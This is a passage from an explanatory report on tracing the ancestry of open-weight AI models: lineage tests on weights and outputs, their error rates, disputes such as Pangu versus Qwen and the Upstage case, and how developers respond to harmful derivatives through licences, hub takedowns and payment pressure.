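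Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim. If Robinson is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5, far more than a hobbyist would use for a fine-tune. But the fraction measures computing, not the share of the model that came from Kimi, because Cursor's training started from Kimi's roughly one trillion weights.

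Cursor's use of Kimi appears to have been legitimate. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said on 20 March that it was proud to provide the foundation, and that Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Kimi's licence reportedly requires credit from products with more than 100 million monthly users or revenue above a set level. The statement suggests that Moonshot didn't think Cursor had broken the terms. So a modifier can have permission to use a model even when the public record doesn't mention the parent model.

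Naming a parent model can also have drawbacks. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor later told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. There is no evidence that this risk explains the silence in March, but other companies may now hesitate to fill in a base-model field.

### Why downloads don't measure use

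A hub's download counter is a poor substitute for this missing information because it counts file transfers, many of which are automatic. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 get a disproportionate number of downloads because old software keeps fetching them. One example is OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses but that a popular program for running language models downloads every time its developers test a change.

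To reduce the distortion, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For some comparisons they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, reasoning that people move on to newer models while automatic systems don't. These corrections make trends more believable, but the one-year limit discards any real use of older models.

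Download counts can also understate heavy use. Airbnb could have downloaded Qwen once and then used it to answer 80,000 messages a day for months. A hospital group could copy one file to 50 clinics. The 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could therefore represent far fewer or far more than 3 million users.

Northlake also can't use downloads to estimate how many derivatives it hasn't found, the way an inspector can compare a mine's sales with its capacity. Suppose Heron has 50,000 downloads and 300 declared derivatives. One person could have made all 300 from a single download. The other 49,999 downloads could have led to no derivatives or to thousands of private ones, so no total would look suspicious.

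Running a model takes processor time, and two customers can't use the same hour on a processor. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.5 would take up about 520 gigabytes, so most companies would have to rent machines to run it. A hosting company such as Fireworks may know which models its customers load, which makes it a possible control point for very large models. Heron needs less than 5 gigabytes at the same precision, so anyone with a decent laptop can run a derivative of it without a hosting company.

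## Testing a model's ancestry from its weights and outputs

The anonymous account deleted the list of Kestrel's parent models, but the hospital can still look for traces of those models in Kestrel's weights.

### Why a child's weights resemble its parent's

Models trained separately from scratch start with different random weights, and their finished weights have almost nothing in common, even if the models have the same design and give similar answers. Fine-tuning starts with the parent model's finished weights and usually changes them only a little, so most of the fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the corresponding weights in the parent.

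The simplest way to measure this is cosine similarity. Write out the weights of two models as two long lists, a and b. Then

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no tendency to agree. With millions of weights, chance agreements and disagreements cancel out, so unrelated models usually score very close to 0. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a popular open-weight model, with the original and got 0.998. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, the copy scored 0.003.

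The cosine similarity between two related models' weights stays high after quantization and ordinary fine-tuning. One fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent. But the calculation compares weights one by one, so it only works when the two models' weight tables are the same size.

A per-layer spread curve is a cruder measure that remains useful after more training. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with its own tables of weights. The researcher takes the same kind of table from every layer and plots its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weights vary around their average, from the first layer to the last. The researcher then puts two models' curves on the same scale and calculates their correlation, which is 1 if the curves have the same shape. Many individual weights can change without altering the curve much, so the method works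 after long further training as well as fine-tuning. It can also compare models with tables of different sizes. But it reduces each table of millions of numbers to a single point, and two unrelated models can have similar curves.

The third measure compares the spectra of the models' weight tables. A table of weights turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions more than others. The amounts of stretching are the table's singular values, and its spectrum is the full set of them, from largest to smallest. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, proposed using spectra to detect models whose makers falsely claim to have trained them from scratch. Some rearrangements of the weights change the individual numbers but not the spectrum, so spectra can still match when cosine similarity is low.

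### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, from July 2026, combines these three measures with a fourth, which compares the short lists of scaling factors and offsets in each layer. A scan of one model goes like this:

1. The program reads the start of the model file, which lists the name, size and position of every table.
2. A fixed rule selects which weights to sample. In each large table it picks 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, about half a million in all. The rule depends on the table's role, layer and size but not on its contents, so two models of the same shape give samples from exactly the same places.
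3. The program downloads only the parts it needs. For a model with 7 billion weights that means 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes around two minutes on an ordinary connection.
4. It compares the samples with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. Some of these are there to catch mistakes, such as OpenLLaMA, which has the same design as Llama but separately trained weights.
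5. A statistical formula turns the four measures into a probability that the model descends from each candidate. If the program can't calculate one of the measures, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing data can't push a model towards an accusation.
6. A probability of 0.90 or more counts as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90 the program reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

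Bin Adil and Aamir evaluated the tool on 13 of their 15 test models. It ranked the true parent first among eight candidates all 13 times. They also ran it on 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families, and none reached 0.90. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for a false one was 0.66. The report on the tool says that no score fell in the inconclusive band, but 0.66 does, so the tool would have labelled at least one unrelated pair as suggestive.

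The other two test models didn't count towards the score because the tool can't fully handle them. One was in a compressed format that the tool can't unpack. The tool ranked the right parent first but didn't report whether it matched. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool detected the different number of layers and reported no match, although SOLAR-10.7B does have a parent. A hospital that gets "no match" for a model therefore can't conclude that someone trained it from scratch.

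The tool is better at identifying the parent than at determining how it was modified. It classified one very light fine-tune as a quantized copy. At 4 bits per weight or fewer, rounding moves the weights about as far as light fine-tuning does. A scan of the hobbyist's 4-bit copy of the clinical model should point to Heron, but it couldn't show whether anyone had fine-tuned Heron before quantizing it.

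### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Kestrel is a merge, and the hospital would like to know what went into it. The same samples can answer this too. Most merging methods calculate each new weight as a weighted sum of the parents' weights at the same position, at least approximately. Let y be the sample from the merged model, and x₁, x₂ and so on the samples from its parents. Then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

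and the α values are the recipe. Since the relationship holds at every position separately, it holds for a sample as well as for the whole model.

The usual way to find the α values is least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. It works badly here when applied directly, because the parents are fine-tunes of one base model and their weights are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. Many different sets of α values therefore fit almost equally well, and a little noise can change which set fits best.

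Bin Adil and Aamir get round this with the rule that the weights add up to one. If x₀ is the base model, its share must be whatever the other parents leave, or 1 − α₁ − α₂ − …. Putting that into the first formula and subtracting x₀ from both sides gives

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Everything the models inherited from the base has cancelled out, leaving only the changes made by each fine-tune. Separate fine-tunes usually change the weights in very different directions, so their contributions are easy to tell apart.

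Suppose each model has only three weights. The base is (10, 10, 10), and the two parents are (11, 10, 10) and (10, 12, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.993. Their merge is (10.6, 10.8, 10). Subtracting the base leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the merge, (1, 0, 0) for the first parent and (0, 2, 0) for the second. If α₁ and α₂ are the parents' shares of the merge, the first position gives α₁ × 1 = 0.6, and the second gives α₂ × 2 = 0.8, so α₂ is 0.4. The shares add up to 1, so the merge is 60 per cent the first parent and 40 per cent the second, with no additional share from the base.

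Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on real merges whose makers had published their settings. NeuralPipe-7B mixes two fine-tunes of Mistral in proportions that vary from layer to layer. For the attention tables, which control how the model relates words to one another, the estimated proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones and were off by at most 0.048. Monarch-7B has three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. So merged models retain measurable traces of their parents.

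A close fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge, because adding a second candidate parent almost always reduces the error a little. The tool therefore measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it allows a mixture. For NeuralPipe, 78 per cent disappeared. An ordinary fine-tune from the same family can reach about 25 per cent, so the tool calls a model a merge only at 30 per cent or above. Monarch is a merge but reached only 22 per cent, and the tool labelled it "ambiguous", even though it estimated the parents' shares nearly correctly. Monarch's maker had used a method that randomly discards some of each parent's changes, and two of the parents were very similar.

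The method also needs a list of candidate ancestors, and a wrong list gives a misleading recipe. For example, AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch alone, and the fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list included older ancestors but not Monarch, the fit gave one of them a share of 0.44, although the tool still did not classify the model as a merge.

This could easily happen with Kestrel. If the hospital tested it against only Heron and the clinical model, the fit would give each about half, and the no-refusal changes would remain as unexplained error. The hospital would learn that Kestrel contained something else, but to find out what, it would need a copy of the no-refusal model, which its maker may have deleted.

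### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is the same whichever of two models comes first in the formula, so it can't show which is the parent. If the clinical firm and a competitor publish similar models and each accuses the other of copying, upload dates might help, but someone can upload an old model late or delete the original.

Witness Overlap, the method from Li and colleagues, determines which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, called a witness. In the three-weight example, the directions from the base to the two fine-tunes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. From the first fine-tune, the directions to the base and the other fine-tune are (−1, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), which have a similarity of about 0.45. The second similarity is higher because moving from one fine-tune to the other partly means undoing the first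 one's changes to the base. The method therefore picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent.

Across 176 language models in 16 families, the average similarity was 0.023 from the parent's side and 0.553 from the child's. The method got the direction right in 95.3 per cent of cases with one witness and 99.4 per cent when averaging over all available witnesses. Nearly half of the single-witness errors came from the family of one very small model, SmolLM2-135M.

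The method only applies once someone has established that the models are related. Most of the models in the test were direct children of the base, so there is less evidence about long chains of fine-tunes. Li and colleagues did train five chains of three successive fine-tunes, and the method ordered the models correctly in all five.

### When the weights are out of reach

None of these comparisons works on a model whose weights aren't public, such as Cursor's Composer 2. But some services return the probability the model gives to each word of a text. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use those probabilities to work out a family tree of models.

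The TRACE method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model give higher probability to its training examples, and its children partly inherit the increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes the clinical model again, on insurance letters. The new model should do better than Heron on both clinical notes and insurance letters, but better than the clinical model only on insurance letters. The most likely parent is therefore the model that the new one outperforms on exactly one task and does no worse than on any other.

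TRACE-Edge, the main version, scores every possible parent and child on this basis:

score = largest improvement − the larger of (second-largest improvement, largest decline)

It then finds the tree with the highest total score. TRACE-Set, the other version, lists the tasks that each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent with exactly one fewer task. It needs a threshold for what counts as learning a task, and the researchers set that threshold using other trees.

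Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each and measured how often each method identified the right parent. They tested the models once with the examples used for fine-tuning and once with new examples of the same kind.

| Method | With the fine-tuning examples | With fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Name the original model every time | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Compare the models' outputs | 0.620 | 0.507 |
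| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |

A company that hired a contractor to fine-tune a model would have the original examples. Northlake wouldn't have the clinical firm's notes, so the right-hand column is closer to its position. In that column, TRACE-Edge beat a plain comparison of outputs by only 5 percentage points, and its accuracy varied widely from tree to tree.

The test was also easier than a real search. The researchers gave the methods the original model and a list of tasks that included every one used in the tree. No tree had missing models or merges. Few families on a public hub would meet those conditions. Anyone who can get the weights should use them, because when Ogawa and colleagues did, simple distances between models recovered every parent–child link, though not which model was the parent.

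Showing that two models are related is easier than placing them in a family tree. A test published by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena checks whether two models predict the same next word more often than unrelated models do. When Li and colleagues ran it on their own collection of models, it identified 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. A test like this could have helped Cursor's customers link its model to Kimi K2.5, if they had thought to compare the two and Cursor's training hadn't changed the model's predictions too much.

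### Marks planted before release

A developer can make a model easier to detect by planting a mark in it before release. The developer might train the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret phrase, or write a hidden pattern into the weights. Northlake could test a suspicious online service for a secret phrase by typing in the prompt, since an unrelated model would be very unlikely to produce the phrase by chance.

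Northlake can't add a mark to copies of Heron that people have already downloaded. It could mark Heron's successor, but the mark might not last. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) cites a 2022 review of marks in image classifiers, which found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (the removal of less important weights). Marks in language models may be more or less durable.

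People can also use marks and fingerprints to support false claims. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who seeks credit for a successful model by presenting a close relative of it, such as its grandparent, as their own work and as the model's direct parent. A similarity test would confirm that the two models are related. The paper proposes a trusted authority with access to both models and to training evidence that the claimant can't alter, but no such authority exists for most models on a hub.

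### What zero errors in 107 trials allows

Northlake could use a tool like modelDNA to search a whole hub for Heron's descendants. At two minutes each, scanning 2.9 million repositories would take one computer about 11 years, or 1,000 computers about four days. A large company could afford this, but even a low error rate would produce many false matches.

Suppose that the tool wrongly matches a fraction p of unrelated pairs. The chance of getting through 107 unrelated pairs without an error is

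(1 − p)¹⁰⁷

If the tool's true error rate were 2.8 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on 107 pairs. By the usual statistical convention, a perfect result on those pairs therefore can't rule out an error rate that high. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.) At that rate, comparing Heron with a million unrelated models would produce about 28,000 false matches. If the hub also held 1,000 real descendants of Heron and the tool found them all, only about one match in 29 would be correct.

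This bound is rough because it assumes 107 independent trials, whereas Bin Adil and Aamir made their pairs by reusing 13 test models and eight candidate parents. Thakur and Khoury point out that how much such a test can show depends on the number of separately trained models, not the number of pairs. With only eight independent trials, a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate above 30 per cent. The real rate could also be far below 3 per cent, since the highest false score was well short of the threshold, but the test is too small to show this.

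Other tests have the same weakness. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, using a method that takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. But 90 unrelated pairs without an error can't rule out a false-match rate of about 3.3 per cent. The larger test by Li and colleagues had one error in 2,400 pairs, which would mean about 400 false matches per million, and perhaps as many as 2,000. Its pairs also shared models, because it compared each of 160 descendants with the 15 base models it didn't descend from.

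Northlake could still use a scan to shortlist models and then apply a different test to each one. It couldn't multiply the two error rates to get a combined rate, because two tests of the same weights may fail for the same reason. It should check by hand before accusing anyone.

### Pangu and Qwen

Bin Adil and Aamir describe two cases from 2024 in which comparing weights exposed false claims. In June, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September, others compared the weights of Reflection-70B and found that they didn't support its maker's claims of a breakthrough fine-tune.

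A dispute in July 2025 ended less clearly. An anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each word, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its weights for every word. The group thought Huawei had copied Qwen's weights into the larger design and then trained the result further.

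Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the accusation on per-layer spread curves. The correlations for four kinds of attention table were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's AI laboratory replied a day after the paper appeared. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

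A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence of shared ancestry only if separately trained models rarely score that high. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and several of the twelve were Qwen models. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the Pangu result was only slightly above the top of that range. Yoon and colleagues treat this spread as natural variation among models that share training methods and equipment. If such models can reach 0.9 without one descending from another, Huawei might have reached 0.927 by training its model in a similar way to Alibaba. The curves also have only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so each curve contains less independent evidence than its number of points suggests.

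The paper had other evidence. The tables outside the attention mechanism also matched closely, and spread curves stayed nearly the same in several models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba had converted to a mixture of experts. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team. This suggests Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

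A later comparison suggests the method was decent but not conclusive. Wizwand's public leaderboard, *Model Fingerprinting on Model Fingerprinting Dataset All*, lists it as finding 75 per cent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, while AWM found all the related pairs. The scores appear to come from AWM's own test pairs, so they may favour AWM.

The accusation against Huawei was plausible but unproven. A p-value would have been more informative than a correlation, because it gives the chance that two independently trained models would look at least this similar. *Independence Tests for Language Models* shows how to calculate exact p-values for some comparisons. modelDNA prints the range of scores for unrelated models beside each result, a feature Bin Adil and Aamir introduced because of the Pangu dispute.

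### A false accusation in Korea

Six months later, a much weaker comparison led to a false accusation. The Korean company Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another AI company, claimed that Solar was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer, were 96.8 per cent similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

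Upstage held a public meeting the next day, streamed it on YouTube and presented its training records, including logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Ko admitted that he had published the claim before checking it further, and apologised on 3 January.

According to Digital Today, Upstage's explanation was that the weights Ko compared make up about 0.0004 per cent of the model and that their cosine similarity is naturally high in any two language models. To see why, suppose one model's weights are (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and another's are (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but only because all the numbers are close to 1. If you subtract 1 from each, the similarity falls to exactly 0.

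An analysis published in Ko's own code repository, *solar vs glm*, later made this correction. The correlation between Solar and GLM fell almost to zero, as it did for an unrelated model, while a real derivative of GLM still had a correlation of about 1. The analysis concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another.

Tests that compare models' internal activity can also make unrelated models look related. CKA, a common score, measures how similarly two models respond to the same inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that the score can reach 0.976 for unrelated data with 200 inputs, each represented by 8,192 numbers. A known correction removes most of this bias, but at least one published fingerprinting method uses the uncorrected score with 200 inputs.

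Upstage could clear its name because it had kept its training records. The Korean science ministry accepts a model as trained from scratch if its weights started out random and someone has verified the full training log and checkpoints, according to Newsspace (2026). That same month, the ministry applied the rule to eliminate another entrant, Naver Cloud, over the weights of one component, an encoder, as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports. Small developers and hobbyists often don't keep training logs and checkpoints, so they would find it much harder to answer a false match.

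### Removing what all models share

Thakur and Khoury apply the lesson of the Korean case to a much larger part of the model. In most language models, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Part of the correction comes from two tables of weights that the model uses one after the other. Multiplying these tables together gives a square table, M. In trained models, the diagonal of M has a distinctive pattern regardless of who trained them, so a test based on that pattern can't show whether two models are related. In one experiment, such a test did slightly worse than guessing.

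Thakur and Khoury therefore remove the shared part:

R = M − (average diagonal entry of M) × I

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then calculate the cosine similarity of R in the two models, layer by layer, and average the results. They call this a centred residual signature.

The paper tries its test on Llama 2 and ten other models of the same shape. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored 0.995 and 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. Seven separately trained models scored close to zero. The paper says all seven were below 0.00005, but its table lists one at 0.0004. Even that is about 800 times lower than Code Llama's score, so the mistake doesn't affect the result.

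Like cosine similarity, the signature can't show which model came first, and it works only for models with the same number and width of layers. But it cleanly separates related models from unrelated ones even after extensive further training, at least in this family.

### Models that inherit only behaviour

Research cited by Bin Adil and Aamir has shown that someone who is determined enough can modify a model to defeat the known fingerprints. No test of the weights can detect distillation, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

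Thakur and Khoury measured this with small language models of about 30 million weights, training new models from fresh random weights to imitate existing ones. The students scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, while unrelated models scored 0.003. The students' predictions had become more like their teachers', but their weights showed no sign of it.

A scan could even be misleading for Wren, the model that the start-up trained on Kestrel's answers. If Wren began as another company's open-weight model, modelDNA might correctly identify that model as its parent with high confidence. A hospital reading the result would have no reason to look for Kestrel, although Kestrel may be why Wren answers questions that Heron refuses.

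Comparing answers instead might reveal that Wren and Kestrel share unusual phrases or mistakes. But two models can also give similar answers because their makers trained both on the same public text or on a third model's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to add tests of behaviour to modelDNA and label them experimental. Until such tests are reliable, the best evidence of distillation will usually be the start-up's training data or the records of whoever was running Kestrel when it answered several hundred thousand questions.

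## What a developer can do about a harmful derivative

Suppose a journalist emails Northlake a link to Kestrel's page and some of Kestrel's answers to questions that Heron refuses. Northlake compares the weights and confirms that Kestrel comes from Heron. Northlake can't switch Kestrel off, so it has to persuade someone else to act. That could be the uploader, the hub, a company that runs Kestrel for customers, or the users.

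### What the licence lets Northlake demand

Northlake's claim against the uploader depends on the licence it chose when it released Heron.

| Licence family | Limits on use | Terms for derivatives | What Northlake could demand over Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (Apache 2.0, MIT) | None | Keep the licence text and notices | Put the notices back |
| Community licence with a use policy (Llama, Gemma) | A list of banned uses | Vary; Gemma's terms must go with every copy | Put the terms back and stop any banned use |
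| Responsible-AI licence (the OpenRAIL family) | A list of banned uses | Any new licence must include at least the same bans | The same, even if someone has relicensed the model |

The rule in the last row comes from the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which some image models use.

A developer that picks a permissive licence can't easily add limits later. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without asking anyone to accept terms, and it lists every condition for passing the work on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that this leaves no legal room for a separate use policy. Alibaba has published a use policy for Qwen, but it releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and their pages don't mention the policy. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4 per cent had permissive licences and 21.2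 per cent referred to a use policy.

Under the other two kinds of licence, Northlake would probably have to show that someone had used Kestrel for something the licence bans. Use policies mostly list banned uses, and merging a model with a less cautious one may not be among them.

Developers have rarely tested these terms in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that no AI developer had yet sued for damages or a court order over its terms, although some had suspended accounts. For example, Stable Diffusion's developer had not sued the many people who used the model to make sexual images of others without consent, although its licence bans using it to harass people. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models, but under California's business law, not a model licence.

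Henderson and Lemley think developers have held back from enforcing their licences because they might lose in court. A licence of this kind depends on copyright, and a court might decide that weights are purely functional and therefore not protected by it. A contract could still bind the people who agreed to it, but the anonymous account downloaded a stranger's merge and may never have seen Heron's licence. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

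Later evidence of enforcement consists mostly of companies describing their own policies. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the Flux image models, says that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, and that it may ban users. According to a page on NVIDIA's site, Black Forest Labs may also randomly check whether known users of one Flux model have filters or human review in place. These statements don't show how often the company acts or whether anyone complies.

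A licence can work without a lawsuit when the other side is a company with something to lose. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), businesses can be expected to follow use policies because breaking them is a legal risk. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to check the licence history of any modified model before they deploy it. The clinical software firm would probably answer a letter from Northlake within days. Northlake would have to find out who runs the anonymous account before it could sue, and the case could then take years.

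Copies of a harmful derivative remain even after a developer's claim succeeds. Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled a system's ability to label its output as AI-made. The licensee must then stop using the system, but revoking the licence doesn't delete any files.

### Asking a hub to remove the files

A hub can take Kestrel's page down in minutes. Northlake needs to convince the hub that the model breaks a rule, but it doesn't need to know who uploaded it.

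Hubs find it hard to write rules against harmful derivatives. Gorwa and Veale (2023) note that a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool, so a hub can't moderate it as it would a photograph. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, but a model that can reproduce an actress's face produces no such image until someone asks for one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) says that all models of identifiable people probably break another Hugging Face rule, which covers content published without the consent of those it represents. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* says that nothing in the policy explicitly forbids such models.

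Kestrel's removal is even less certain. Hugging Face hosts thousands of language models whose makers removed the safeguards, so Northlake can't assume the site will take a model down just for answering questions that Heron refuses.

Removal can be slow and partial even when the breach is clear. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one of a teenage-looking actress. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed only some of them and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. A year later, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the non-profit AI Forensics reported that Hugging Face was still hosting tools for sexual deepfakes.

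Hubs are better at limiting harmful models when they check models before publishing them. Hawkins and colleagues cite an update in which Civitai, the largest hub for image models, said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing another five to ten models a month.

### How many harmful derivatives researchers have found

Northlake could report Kestrel by hand, but the wider problem involves thousands of models. The main counts come from three studies. Hawkins and colleagues looked for models of real people. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covered image models across a much wider range of harms. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covered language models without safeguards.

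| Study | What it counted | Where and when | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models tagged "Celebrity" | Civitai, November 2022 to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wang and colleagues | Image models advertised for something that a major hub restricts | Eight hubs, October 2022 to May 2026 | 23,947 |
| 10a Labs | Language models with safeguards removed | Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

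People had downloaded the 34,439 Civitai models almost 15 million times. Uploaders chose the tags themselves, so the researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these were for making images of identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Some of the people were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the study doesn't show how many of the models people used for sexual content. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the Civitai models "sexy", but they had a reason not to advertise sexual use, because the site banned sexual images of real people.

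Wang and colleagues searched for 99 terms taken from the hubs' own rules and had GPT-5 classify the results from each model's description. About 76 per cent of the models they counted were for sexual content, and 38 per cent were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property (a model can be in both groups). The total therefore includes fan art as well as serious abuse. Only 935 models were for likenesses of real people, far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Civitai banned such models between the two studies, but the methods differ too much for the gap to measure the ban's effect.

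10a Labs also used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results, but didn't check a sample by hand, so GPT-5's error rate is unknown. In two 2025 studies that 10a Labs cites, Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 language models with safeguards removed, and Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000. These totals may be closer to 10a Labs' than they look, because its originals and copies add up to 11,635. Sokhansanj found that the models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so many still refused some.

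People published about 89 new original models of this kind a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found a larger number, more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, by searching for terms that people associate with abusive imagery. This figure deserves less weight because one of the terms was "realistic", which appears in the descriptions of many harmless models.

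### Copies of a removed model

Other people repackaged each original in the 10a Labs data 2.4 times on average, usually by quantizing it. If Hugging Face removed only the original, the smaller versions that most people can run would stay online, so Northlake would need to find and report the copies as well.

Three accounts made 52 per cent of these copies, while 61 per cent of the people who remove safeguards had published only one such model. Acting against a few large repackagers would therefore affect many more files than pursuing the original makers one by one. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that those models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many.

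Hashes could make exact copies easier to catch. People who re-upload banned models often give them meaningless names such as "Test model", but renaming a file doesn't change its hash. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed. Sharing hashes would have caught Kestrel if a hub had already banned the merge it came from, but it wouldn't catch a quantized copy.

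### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai depends on card payments for memberships and for Buzz, a currency people spend to generate images. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual and self-harm content under pressure from payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Civitai left models of real people online but made them harder to find and stopped the models' creators from earning money from them.

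This wasn't enough. In May Civitai announced that it would lose card payments from the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The site then decided to remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), says it had to do this that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Payments weren't the only cause, since Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

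Civitai went on to delete at least 50,000 models of real people, according to the research behind *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), which used a dataset of 231,252 Civitai models. Payment companies got Civitai to act in about a month, after years of complaints had failed. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a similar site, Tensor.Art, also restricted sexual and celebrity models because of payment companies.

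Some of the models soon reappeared. Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and hundreds of people joined a Discord group to save them. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Their pages there didn't show what the models were for, but a separate website listed them under their original names.

Wang and colleagues found signs of an earlier move on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first rule change, when an archive site with no published content rules added a large batch of Civitai models. They call this a migration, which is probably too strong, because the archive only lists copies of models from other hubs and the spike could be a bulk import by a few archivists. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself also hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Of the 8,318 harmful models they found on the archive,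 a ban had removed 997 from Civitai, but these were still available through the archive.

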